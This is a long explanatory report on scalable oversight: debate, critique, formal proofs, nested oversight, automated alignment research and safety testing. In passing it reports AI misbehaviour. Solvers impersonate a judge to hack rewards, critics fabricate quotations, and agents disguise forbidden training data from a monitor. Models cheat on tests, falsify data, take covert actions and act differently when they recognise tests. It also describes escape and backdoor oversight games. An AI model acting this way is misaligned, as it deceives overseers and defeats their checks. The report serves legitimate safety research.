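Debate was more useful for catching a strong model's mistakes. The researchers separately examined cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text questions without an article, that answer was right 84% of the time. In consultancy, judges found the adviser about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers, though they also rejected more right ones. That is often a good tradeoff in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

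Experiments with more recent models have not settled the matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. The human judges were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. The share who chose the correct statement out of two rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. Consultancy did not improve accuracy.

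So debate helped people overcome false beliefs, but 58% is not far above guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, did better, with a rise from 46% to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate produced no measurable improvement.

Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The paper's title slightly overstates the contrast, because most of the models already knew most of the answers and had little room to improve. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, so that they also started near 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points and GPT-4o gained seven. Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate, and the copies with false beliefs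 moved further from the truth.

In panels of three copies of Sonnet 4, a lone judge was also more likely to give up a right answer (26% of the time) than a wrong one (18%). In panels of different models, a lone judge was more likely to give up a wrong answer. This is another reason, besides shared blind spots, to use different models as judges.

These results also matter for attempts to combine debate with weak-to-strong training. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a procedure where two helper models argue over whether an answer to a science question is right. The weak supervisor reads their final arguments and labels the answer, and the strong model trains on the labels. This can help only if the arguments improve the labels, and for a judge like Gemma-3-4B they might make the labels worse.

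### Training a model to debate

A debate between models that were not trained to debate is an easy test of the method, because training a model to win also rewards anything that fools the judge, as in RLHF.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this harder test at Google DeepMind, using competition mathematics. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved a problem, and a second copy argued that the solution was wrong. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read both and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver was rewarded with the share of votes in its favour, and the critic with the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

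Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, this behaviour did not become common, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

The peak was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, and the judge could solve 66.7% of the problems on its own. Debate closed 76% of the gap between those two scores, and the version without a critic closed 56%. The paper gives 45% for debate because it measures the gap from the peak without a critic. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

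Debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words or less. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, and the judge accepted them on almost every problem. The researchers think a model will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters, but they admit that a short limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

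They also weakened the judge by turning off its chain of thought and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Critics then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the normal judge's level. This is hopeful for an overseer facing a wider gap, but the result comes only from problems with a definite answer.

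### A single critique

A supervisor may not need a full debate. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a simpler method, where a critic comments once on a proposed answer and the judge then decides whether the answer is right. They tested five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and criticised answers, and the weaker one judged them.

On three pairs, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with full debate than when they heard only from the proposer. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening comment. In those pairs, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting noticeably more right ones.

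On the other two pairs, the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge often stopped checking for itself. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it worked through the problem in 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In debates it did so in 31%, and otherwise tended to summarise the critic's claims.

Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest checking two things before relying on a critic: whether it finds errors better than the judge does, and whether the judge verifies the critic's objections. A more capable new model will probably pass the first check more easily. The second depends on the judge, so a better critic doesn't help, and a tired reviewer could fail it as easily as gpt-oss-20B did. With only five pairs, the researchers can't rule out that some other difference between the models explains the result.

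Another drawback of using the new model as its own critic is that a jump in capability may make its flaws harder to find even as its critiques improve. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to criticise.

### Splitting a task into parts

A supervisor who cannot judge a whole answer may be able to judge its parts. Some participants in Bowman's experiment asked the model whether each of four answers was true or false, restarting the conversation every time, instead of asking which one was right. This exposed contradictions that a single confident explanation would have hidden. They also asked for individual facts and definitions before asking for an overall answer. The researchers did not compare these tactics with others, so the only evidence is the participants' own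 reports.

In a debate, one side can split its claim into parts and the other can pick which part to challenge, so the judge has to settle only that part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses obfuscated arguments, which a dishonest debater can use to abuse this process.

Suppose a debater claims that an enormous number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that none contains a factor. If the number is the product of two huge primes, one of those claims is false. Quick tests can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, so the honest opponent may know that the argument is wrong but not where. If it picks a range at random, it has a 0.1% chance of exposing the lie.

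In prover-estimator debate, the opponent estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to name the false one. In this example, it could give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true, which is compatible with exactly one of them being false. The dishonest debater then gains much less from hiding the error, because the opponent doesn't need to find it to give accurate estimates. This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and it doesn't show that people or language models can estimate probabilities this well.

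### When the model is more persuasive than the judge is careful

People who judge AI arguments also have to resist bad ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They could choose their issues and do research in advance, practised for hours, and stood to win £1,000 bonuses.

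In a follow-up, the experts used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at important moments, but they still lost. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. Its advantage seems to come from producing information faster than a reader can check it, which is a good reason for word limits in debates.

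These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because they did not test whether an equally skilled AI arguing the other side could protect the reader. In theory, an opponent makes a large difference. On the Elo scale, a debater with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, whether the ratings are 1,000 and 1,100 or 2,000 and 2,100. If arguing for the truth is worth 100 points, a jump in persuasiveness that raises both debaters' ratings by the same amount leaves the judge as accurate as before.

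The experiments suggest that debaters have some advantage when they argue for the right answer. Khan and colleagues found that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive, so the judges became more accurate. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debaters had this advantage at every level of skill, but it did not clearly grow with skill on questions where no information was hidden from the judge.

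The size of the lead also depends on the judge. A decisive rebuttal doesn't help the honest debater if the judge can't tell it from a bluff. If a new release makes both debaters so capable that the judge can't follow their arguments, the lead shrinks towards zero and the judge's accuracy falls towards 50%.

### Work that a machine can check

A formal proof avoids the problem of persuasion because good writing and a confident tone don't affect whether it passes. People or models can write a mathematical proof in the programming language Lean precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

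In February 2026 OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems with ordinary written proofs, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the proofs were hard to verify without expert review. By August it was also publishing formal proofs. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents OpenAI's results on ten long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI's account, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people wrote up the arguments with Astra's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files do not contain "sorry", which marks a step without a proof.

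In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported. If an expert needed two weeks for each manuscript, reviewing them all would take about 28 years, whereas a computer can check the formal proofs without any expert time.

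A proof checker can be far less capable than the author of the proof, so a capability jump doesn't weaken it the way it weakens a human judge. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about. For example, a correct proof about every even number below a million does not settle a question about all even numbers. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, but the reader has to understand the subject. A very capable model might also find a bug in the checker.

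Other work has weaker checks, or none.

| Work | Cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program verifies each step | A statement that differs from the intended theorem |
| Program | Automated tests | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Answer about a document | A program confirms the quotations | Misleading selection or interpretation |
| Written proof | None; an expert has to read it | An error that the expert overlooks |
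| Research plan | None; the outcome may take months | Better plans that nobody tried |

Developers can move some work up this table by asking for a different kind of output, such as a formal proof instead of an essay. They can also train models to write more checkable answers. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024), cited by Elasky and colleagues, trained models to write solutions that a smaller model could evaluate. But even tests written by people need checking. While running debates about programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found that some tests in a standard benchmark did not match the written instructions.

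Research judgement is much harder to convert into checkable work. A proof checker can't show whether a theorem is worth proving, and a test suite can't show whether an experiment measures what its designers think it does. A critic could still help by turning a vague doubt into a specific claim, such as that two groups in an experiment differed in more than the treatment. Elasky and colleagues hope debate will work this way but did not test it. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find persuasive nonsense harder to recognise where there is no definite answer. Sandwiching would be one way to test this. Junior researchers, with a model's help, could judge plans for experiments whose results senior researchers already know.

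## Choosing how large a step the supervisor can take

Debate, critique and formal proofs can let a supervisor handle a larger capability gap, but a developer can also keep the gap small by moving up in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. Once the developer trusts the stronger model too, the developer can use it to oversee the next, and so on up to the system people want to use. Bootstrapping with weak labels follows the same pattern in training, but nested oversight can use any method at each stage, including debate, code review and monitoring.

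Shorter steps are easier, but the developer has to take more of them, and a failure at any step undermines all the later ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models this tradeoff mathematically and calculates the best number of steps.

### Scoring supervisors and systems

The model treats oversight as a game between a supervisor and a system that is trying to evade it. Each has an Elo score for that particular task, and the supervisor's chance of winning is

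1 / (1 + 10^((system − supervisor)/400)).

Equal scores give the supervisor a 50% chance. If the system is 400 points ahead, the supervisor wins one game in 11, or 9.1%.

Task scores depend on general ability, which Engels and colleagues also measure on an Elo scale. A task score plotted against general ability is flat at both ends and rises in a straight line between them. On the lower plateau, a player is too weak for a little extra ability to help, as when a toddler plays chess. On the upper plateau, a player has no room to improve, as when perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. The slope of the rising section is the number of task points a player gains for each point of general ability. Supervisors and systems have separate curves because detecting a deception and carrying one out are different skills.

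Scores in a simple counting game roughly followed this shape. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. Scores were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the perfect strategy. The fit was worse for the weaker models.

Once supervisors reach their upper plateau, a more capable supervisor does no better, so intermediate models don't help and a single step is best. If the systems being supervised have reached their own upper plateau, the most capable one is no harder to oversee on that task than the others on the plateau, so the developer can go straight to it in the last step.

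### When smaller steps help

Between the plateaus, the chance that a whole chain works is the product of the chances at each of its *n* steps, because every step has to succeed:

overall chance = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Suppose a target system is 800 points above the first supervisor in general ability, and both slopes are 1. Suppose also that the task gives the supervisor a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability, perhaps because it can read the system's chain of thought or because a program checks the system's quotations. If the supervisor oversees the target in a single step, it is still 400 points behind and succeeds 9.1% of the time.

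If the developer takes four equal steps instead, each system is only 200 points more capable than its supervisor. The supervisor is 200 points ahead on the task and succeeds 76% of the time. The chance that all four steps succeed is 33.3%.

| Number of steps | Points per step | Success per step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 400 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 200 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
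| 8 | 100 | 84.9% | 27.0% |
| 20 | 40 | 88.8% | 9.3% |

Four steps work best here. The supervisor fails 9.1% of the time even against a system of equal ability, so steps beyond the fourth add more risk than they remove, and twenty steps are hardly better than one. Engels and colleagues show that for tasks that favour the supervisor very heavily, the best step size approaches 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, however large the total gap is.

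Splitting the gap into smaller steps lowers the chance of success when the supervisor has no advantage at equal ability. With a 400-point gap, a single step again succeeds 9.1% of the time. With two 200-point steps, each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed 5.8% of the time. Even a very small step succeeds at most half the time, so adding steps only adds chances to fail. A chain of steps therefore makes sense only if the developer has a method that gives the supervisor an advantage at equal ability.

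Strengthening the supervisor also makes the chain much more effective. In the 800-point example, if better tools raise the supervisor's advantage from 400 to 600 points, the success rate rises from 9.1% to 24% for a single step and from 33.3% to 68% for four steps.

Unequal slopes make the supervisor's advantage grow or shrink as general ability rises. Suppose the supervisor starts with the same 400-point advantage but gains only half a task point for each point of general ability, while the system gains a full point. By the top of the 800-point gap, the advantage has disappeared. Four steps now succeed only 8.8% of the time, because the last ones are difficult. Two steps are best, at 12%. If the supervisor has the steeper slope, its advantage grows with each model, and a larger gap calls for more steps.

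### What a jump does to the chain

A capability jump removes the intermediate models required for smaller steps. In the four-step example, suppose progress skips the first intermediate model, so the first step is 400 points instead of 200. The chance of success for the whole chain falls from 33.3% to 28.9%. If progress skips two models, the first step is 600 points and the chance falls to 18.3%. If it skips all three, only a single step remains and the chance is 9.1%.

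The developer may be able to create the missing intermediate models by training smaller versions of the new model or stopping its training early. This takes time and computing power, and each extra model needs testing before anyone trusts it to supervise another. The approach may also fail if the jump comes from a new training method, because a weakened version of the new model may not behave like an intermediate between it and the old one.

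A developer that keeps releasing models has to oversee each one successfully. If a new model arrives every six months and oversight succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that oversight has never failed falls below half in just under seven years. If the developer instead takes half-sized steps every three months, oversight has to succeed about 97.5% of the time at each step to keep the same odds. By comparison, US regulators aim to keep the chance of core damage at a nuclear reactor below one in 10,000 a year. Engels and colleagues cite this standard as a reason to quantify oversight.

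### Four games

To estimate real slopes, the researchers had up to 14 language models play four games against one another, as both supervisors and systems. They fitted lines to the results, then used the best number of steps for each game to calculate the chance of success across a 400-point gap.

| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Who benefits from greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
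|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two debaters argue | Judges, but not debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group discussion | Both sides, supervisors more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot programs with a deliberately hidden flaw | Both sides, systems more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Supervisors, but hardly the escaping AI | 9.4% |

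The 51.7% for Debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other three games, a player acting at random almost never wins, so Debate's higher figure doesn't show that it is far safer.

Wargames shows how looking only at slopes can mislead. Its estimated success rate was the lowest of the four, even though supervisors improved with ability and more capable models were hardly any better at escaping, because the escaping AI started with such a large lead over weak supervisors.

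The Backdoor Code results are the most relevant to code review. Systems gained more from general ability than supervisors did, so the supervisor's initial advantage shrank as models improved. Stronger models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but they were no better at concealing a working one. If that explains their gains, the gains should run out once models nearly always produce a working flaw, although real attacks can be much subtler than the short programs in this game.

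These percentages are too unreliable to base a decision on. The least and most capable models were only 274 points apart, so every figure for a 400-point gap extrapolates beyond any pair that played. The measure of general ability was the rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers and may reward a pleasant style as well as ability. The systems also acted as opponents only because they were instructed to, so their behavior is weak evidence about a model that acquired its own aims in training.

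The researchers tested single steps and assumed that the steps in a chain were independent. If the same conditions decide every step, four steps that each succeed 76% of the time could all succeed much more often than 33.3% of the time. If each supervisor passes on a small flaw that makes its successor less careful, the true figure could be lower. The chain also requires each defeated system to supervise the next one, but losing a game doesn't by itself make a system trustworthy. The model's most useful lesson is therefore that taking smaller steps requires a supervisor that has an advantage at equal ability and keeps it as models improve.

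### AI systems that align their successors

AI labs envision nested oversight as a research programme in which current models help to align the next ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. People and the current model develop alignment methods for its successor and assess how likely the successor is to be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then joins the research on the model after that. People do less of the work with each round. The plan relies on each capability gap being small enough for the current model to do the research its successor requires.

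Leike still favours the goal he announced at OpenAI in 2023, which is to build an AI that does alignment research about as well as people do. According to Transformer, he considers this "much easier" than aligning a superhuman system directly.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can already do some of this research. They chose ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

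1. Four agents survey the research on one failure.
2. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 each propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before they see any results.
3. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules, for example by using test data or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. Each copy trains a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores the result.
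5. The copies share their findings and try again for up to 48 hours.

The score measures what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closes. It is a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that leaves even one unimproved scores zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always appeared in longer automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The agents reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. On sycophancy, for example, the full set-up closed 23% of the distance to a perfect score in one comparison and 29% in another.

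For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method scored higher on all seven, and on average the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The results do show that agents can search through many more methods than people can, at about $4 an hour in model costs compared with the $150 an hour the researchers paid people.

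### One small step up

Most of those experiments used a strong AI researcher to improve much weaker models, the opposite of what nested oversight requires. Chen and colleagues also tested a weaker researcher on a slightly stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch's index, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. That version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. With the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

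This is encouraging evidence for nested oversight, but the step was only two index points, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The result probably overstates Sonnet 5's success, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that same audit score and the researchers reported its best attempt. They don't know whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

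The researchers also looked for cheating, and in the experiments with open models they flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). Most involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but some agents tried to disguise forbidden training data so that the monitor wouldn't detect it. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. However, Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, so the count could miss kinds of cheating that the model doesn't recognize. A version of the study on Anthropic's blog has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower title fits the evidence better, since people already knew how to measure all ten failures.

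An earlier attempt to use an AI-discovered method in production was less successful. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Claude agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in a small weak-to-strong experiment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which could have been noise. The method relied on the strong model's own preferences between answers, and these were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they didn't draw out those preferences well enough, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

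### Research without a score to raise

Agents did much worse on questions that didn't come with a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the model's usual data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

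They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing faulty machines and running hundreds of hours of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the authors later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

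Opus 4.8 also did this work, so the contrast with the ten alignment failures probably comes more from the task than from the model. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw many of the same problems. Still, two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some core team members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, and they disclosed this as a possible bias. Newer models have overtaken both models tested, so the results may already understate what agents can do.

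When the agents failed, they at least reported negative results instead of inventing positive ones, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking. The people judging the agents had also spent months on the same questions and could easily recognise poor work. But a developer who relies on AI research after a capability jump may have no reviewers who know the subject better than the agents.

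### Whether to rely on automated alignment research

The best argument for relying on AI agents for safety research is that not using them may be worse. If AI keeps speeding up capability research while people do safety research at the old pace, safety will fall behind. Alignment already has more promising ideas than researchers to test them, and agents can take over much of the routine work. The experiments with known failures suggest this help is available now. People could spend the time they save on problems that are harder to define.

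Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Many important judgements in alignment have no clear test, and people make systematic mistakes about them. For example, researchers can measure whether a model answers honestly in an experiment, but they must then judge what the result implies about a more capable model in a situation nobody can safely recreate. As with RLHF, training on those judgements rewards research that looks right, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss.

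Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time. Reviewers can catch many such errors today, but the most capable models may eventually produce arguments that no person can follow.

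Even sound studies can lead to a badly wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose ten studies all find that a new model is safe. Each study would always find a safe model safe, and would find an unsafe model safe half the time. If the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the studies, and the studies are independent, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption and would have found any model safe. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 9%. This problem is harder to spot when AIs do the research, because copies of one model may write hundreds of studies with the same hidden weakness.

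In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes, but alignment researchers cannot count on this because the later result might be a dangerous system already in use. A mistake may also spread before anyone notices. Transformer compares the process to a game of telephone, in which an instruction to check work carefully could become an instruction to make it look carefully checked.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. This suits known failures, but choosing the benchmarks is one of the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. A capability jump may also bring failures that were absent or trivial in earlier models, for which no benchmark exists. As a partial remedy, Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict the next generation's failures from what developers knew about previous ones.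 They also expect alignment research to slow relative to capability research, because some serious failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days, and each experiment would then take far longer than 30 minutes.

The evidence supports using agents to reduce known failures when the step up is small, but not letting them decide whether the next model is safe. A developer who wants to take larger steps should first measure how quickly the agents' usefulness declines as the capability gap grows. The developer could repeat the Sonnet 5 experiment with progressively weaker AI researchers working on the same version of Opus 4.8. If a model ten index points behind did almost as well as one two points behind, the developer would have some reason to attempt a larger step, at least for those ten failures.

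Judgement needs a separate test, and Bowkis and colleagues propose one in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Developers could repeat this test with increasingly able agents and the same reviewers, and record the level of ability at which the reviewers begin to miss errors that matter.

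## Testing a new model and deciding whether to hold it back

A developer that knows how large a capability gap its reviewers can handle still has to find out whether the next model is within that limit, early enough to act on the result. It also has to decide how much to trust a good test result and what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

### How often to test

A model's time horizon grows between tests by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*), where *t* is the number of months between tests and *d* is the doubling time in months. A developer that tests every three months can expect 1.7-fold growth between tests if horizons double every four months, and 2.8-fold growth if they double every two months.

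Suppose a developer's safeguards are good enough for models with a horizon of up to 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months and the developer tests quarterly, it has to act once a model reaches 24 hours, because the horizon could pass 40 before the next test. If the horizon doubles every two months, the developer has to act at 14 hours.

These figures cover only growth on the trend, and a jump would come on top of that. Forecasting AI Futures credited Mythos Preview with over eight months of progress in two, which would put it about six months ahead of schedule. At a four-month doubling time, six months of progress is another factor of 2.8. The developer should therefore act at

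action point = limit / (growth between tests × allowance for a jump).

| Months between tests | Growth between tests | Growth including a six-month jump | Action point for a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2-fold | 3.4-fold | 11.9 hours |
| 3 | 1.7-fold | 4.8-fold | 8.4 hours |
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 5 hours |

Testing monthly instead of quarterly only raises the action point from 8.4 to 11.9 hours, because the allowance for a jump stays the same however often the developer tests.

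The margin also has to cover growth in the model's time horizon while better safeguards are built, which could be another 1.7-fold if that takes three months. The measurement may also be too low, since the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than twice the central estimate. With both allowances, a developer that tests quarterly and sets a 40-hour limit would have to act when the measured time horizon reaches a little over two hours. Few companies would accept a margin that wide, although jumps and measurement errors of the sizes it assumes have already occurred.

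### Intervals and thresholds in company policies

Early company policies tied tests to growth in computing power rather than fixed dates. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this to the wider intervals in Anthropic's policy because in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. A dangerous ability might therefore appear within a threefold increase. Testing at every doubling would give a developer at least two tests during a fivefold increase.

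Compute has since become a poorer guide, because reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability without a much larger pre-training run. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically plan evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

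Reviewing models at each stage suits the current pace of development better than reviewing them quarterly. OpenAI had a candidate to succeed GPT-6 Astra within four weeks of Astra's release, so a quarterly test could have missed a model entirely. But the review schedule only determines when the developer tests. The developer still has to decide how far below the danger level a model must be to pass, and must keep testing during long training runs.

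The policies also have to cover models that a company never releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to externally deployed models and, in some cases, to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

OpenAI's top two levels for dangerous capabilities are High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designates Astra the company's first model at this level. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in February, so hacking ability went from one level to the next in about seven months. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, which tests models against current software with no planted flaws, also reported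 a "sharp increase". Yet Astra was on or slightly below trend on Epoch's general index. A margin calculated from general capability could miss a jump in a specific dangerous ability, so each such ability needs its own margin.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold can also depend on how testers score it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge on which experts' most common answers scored 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many of the questions. Counting every refusal as correct gives 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper limit, which is sensible because somebody may find a way round the refusals. But as developers get models to refuse more of these questions, a given score becomes consistent with a wider range of abilities.

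### When the model knows it is being tested

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, published a joint study in September 2025. They tested for covert actions, which OpenAI defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They found such actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Special training greatly reduced the behaviour, but Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicated the results. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate of this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

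Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is badly misaligned. A safe model always passes the test, and a misaligned one that doesn't recognise it fails 70% of the time. After a pass, the chance of misalignment falls to 7%. If a misaligned model recognises the test half the time and then behaves well, a pass lowers the chance only to 14%. If it always recognises the test, the chance stays at 20%. A failure is still strong evidence of misalignment, unless the model misbehaved because it thought nothing was at stake.

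Apollo spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra in six artificial environments. In one, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, had done so in 36 of 100 runs, roughly 200 times as often. But in 41.1% of samples, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. This rose to 50.6% when Astra reasoned for as long as possible. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

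The test awareness Apollo could see doesn't explain a 200-fold improvement. If Astra recognised half the tests and always behaved well in those, its rate in the other half would be about 0.34%, still far below Sol's. Astra may also have recognised tests without writing that down, which could explain more of the improvement, and the test can't rule this out. *Scheming research* also lists a July 2026 paper in which Apollo found that standard reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe will earn a reward. Such a model could pass the test without planning to deceive anyone. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* makes a similar point about many of the tests OpenAI published.

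More realistic tests are a partial remedy. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending. Another model simulated the results of their actions. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases. Astra had 53% fewer flags than Sol overall, and 57% fewer when cases where either model showed this awareness were excluded.

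That is better evidence than the artificial tests provide, but the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less revealing than Sol's. If the share of serious misbehaviour the monitor caught was less than half as large for Astra as for Sol, that alone could account for the difference. Weaker detection seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but it may explain part of it.

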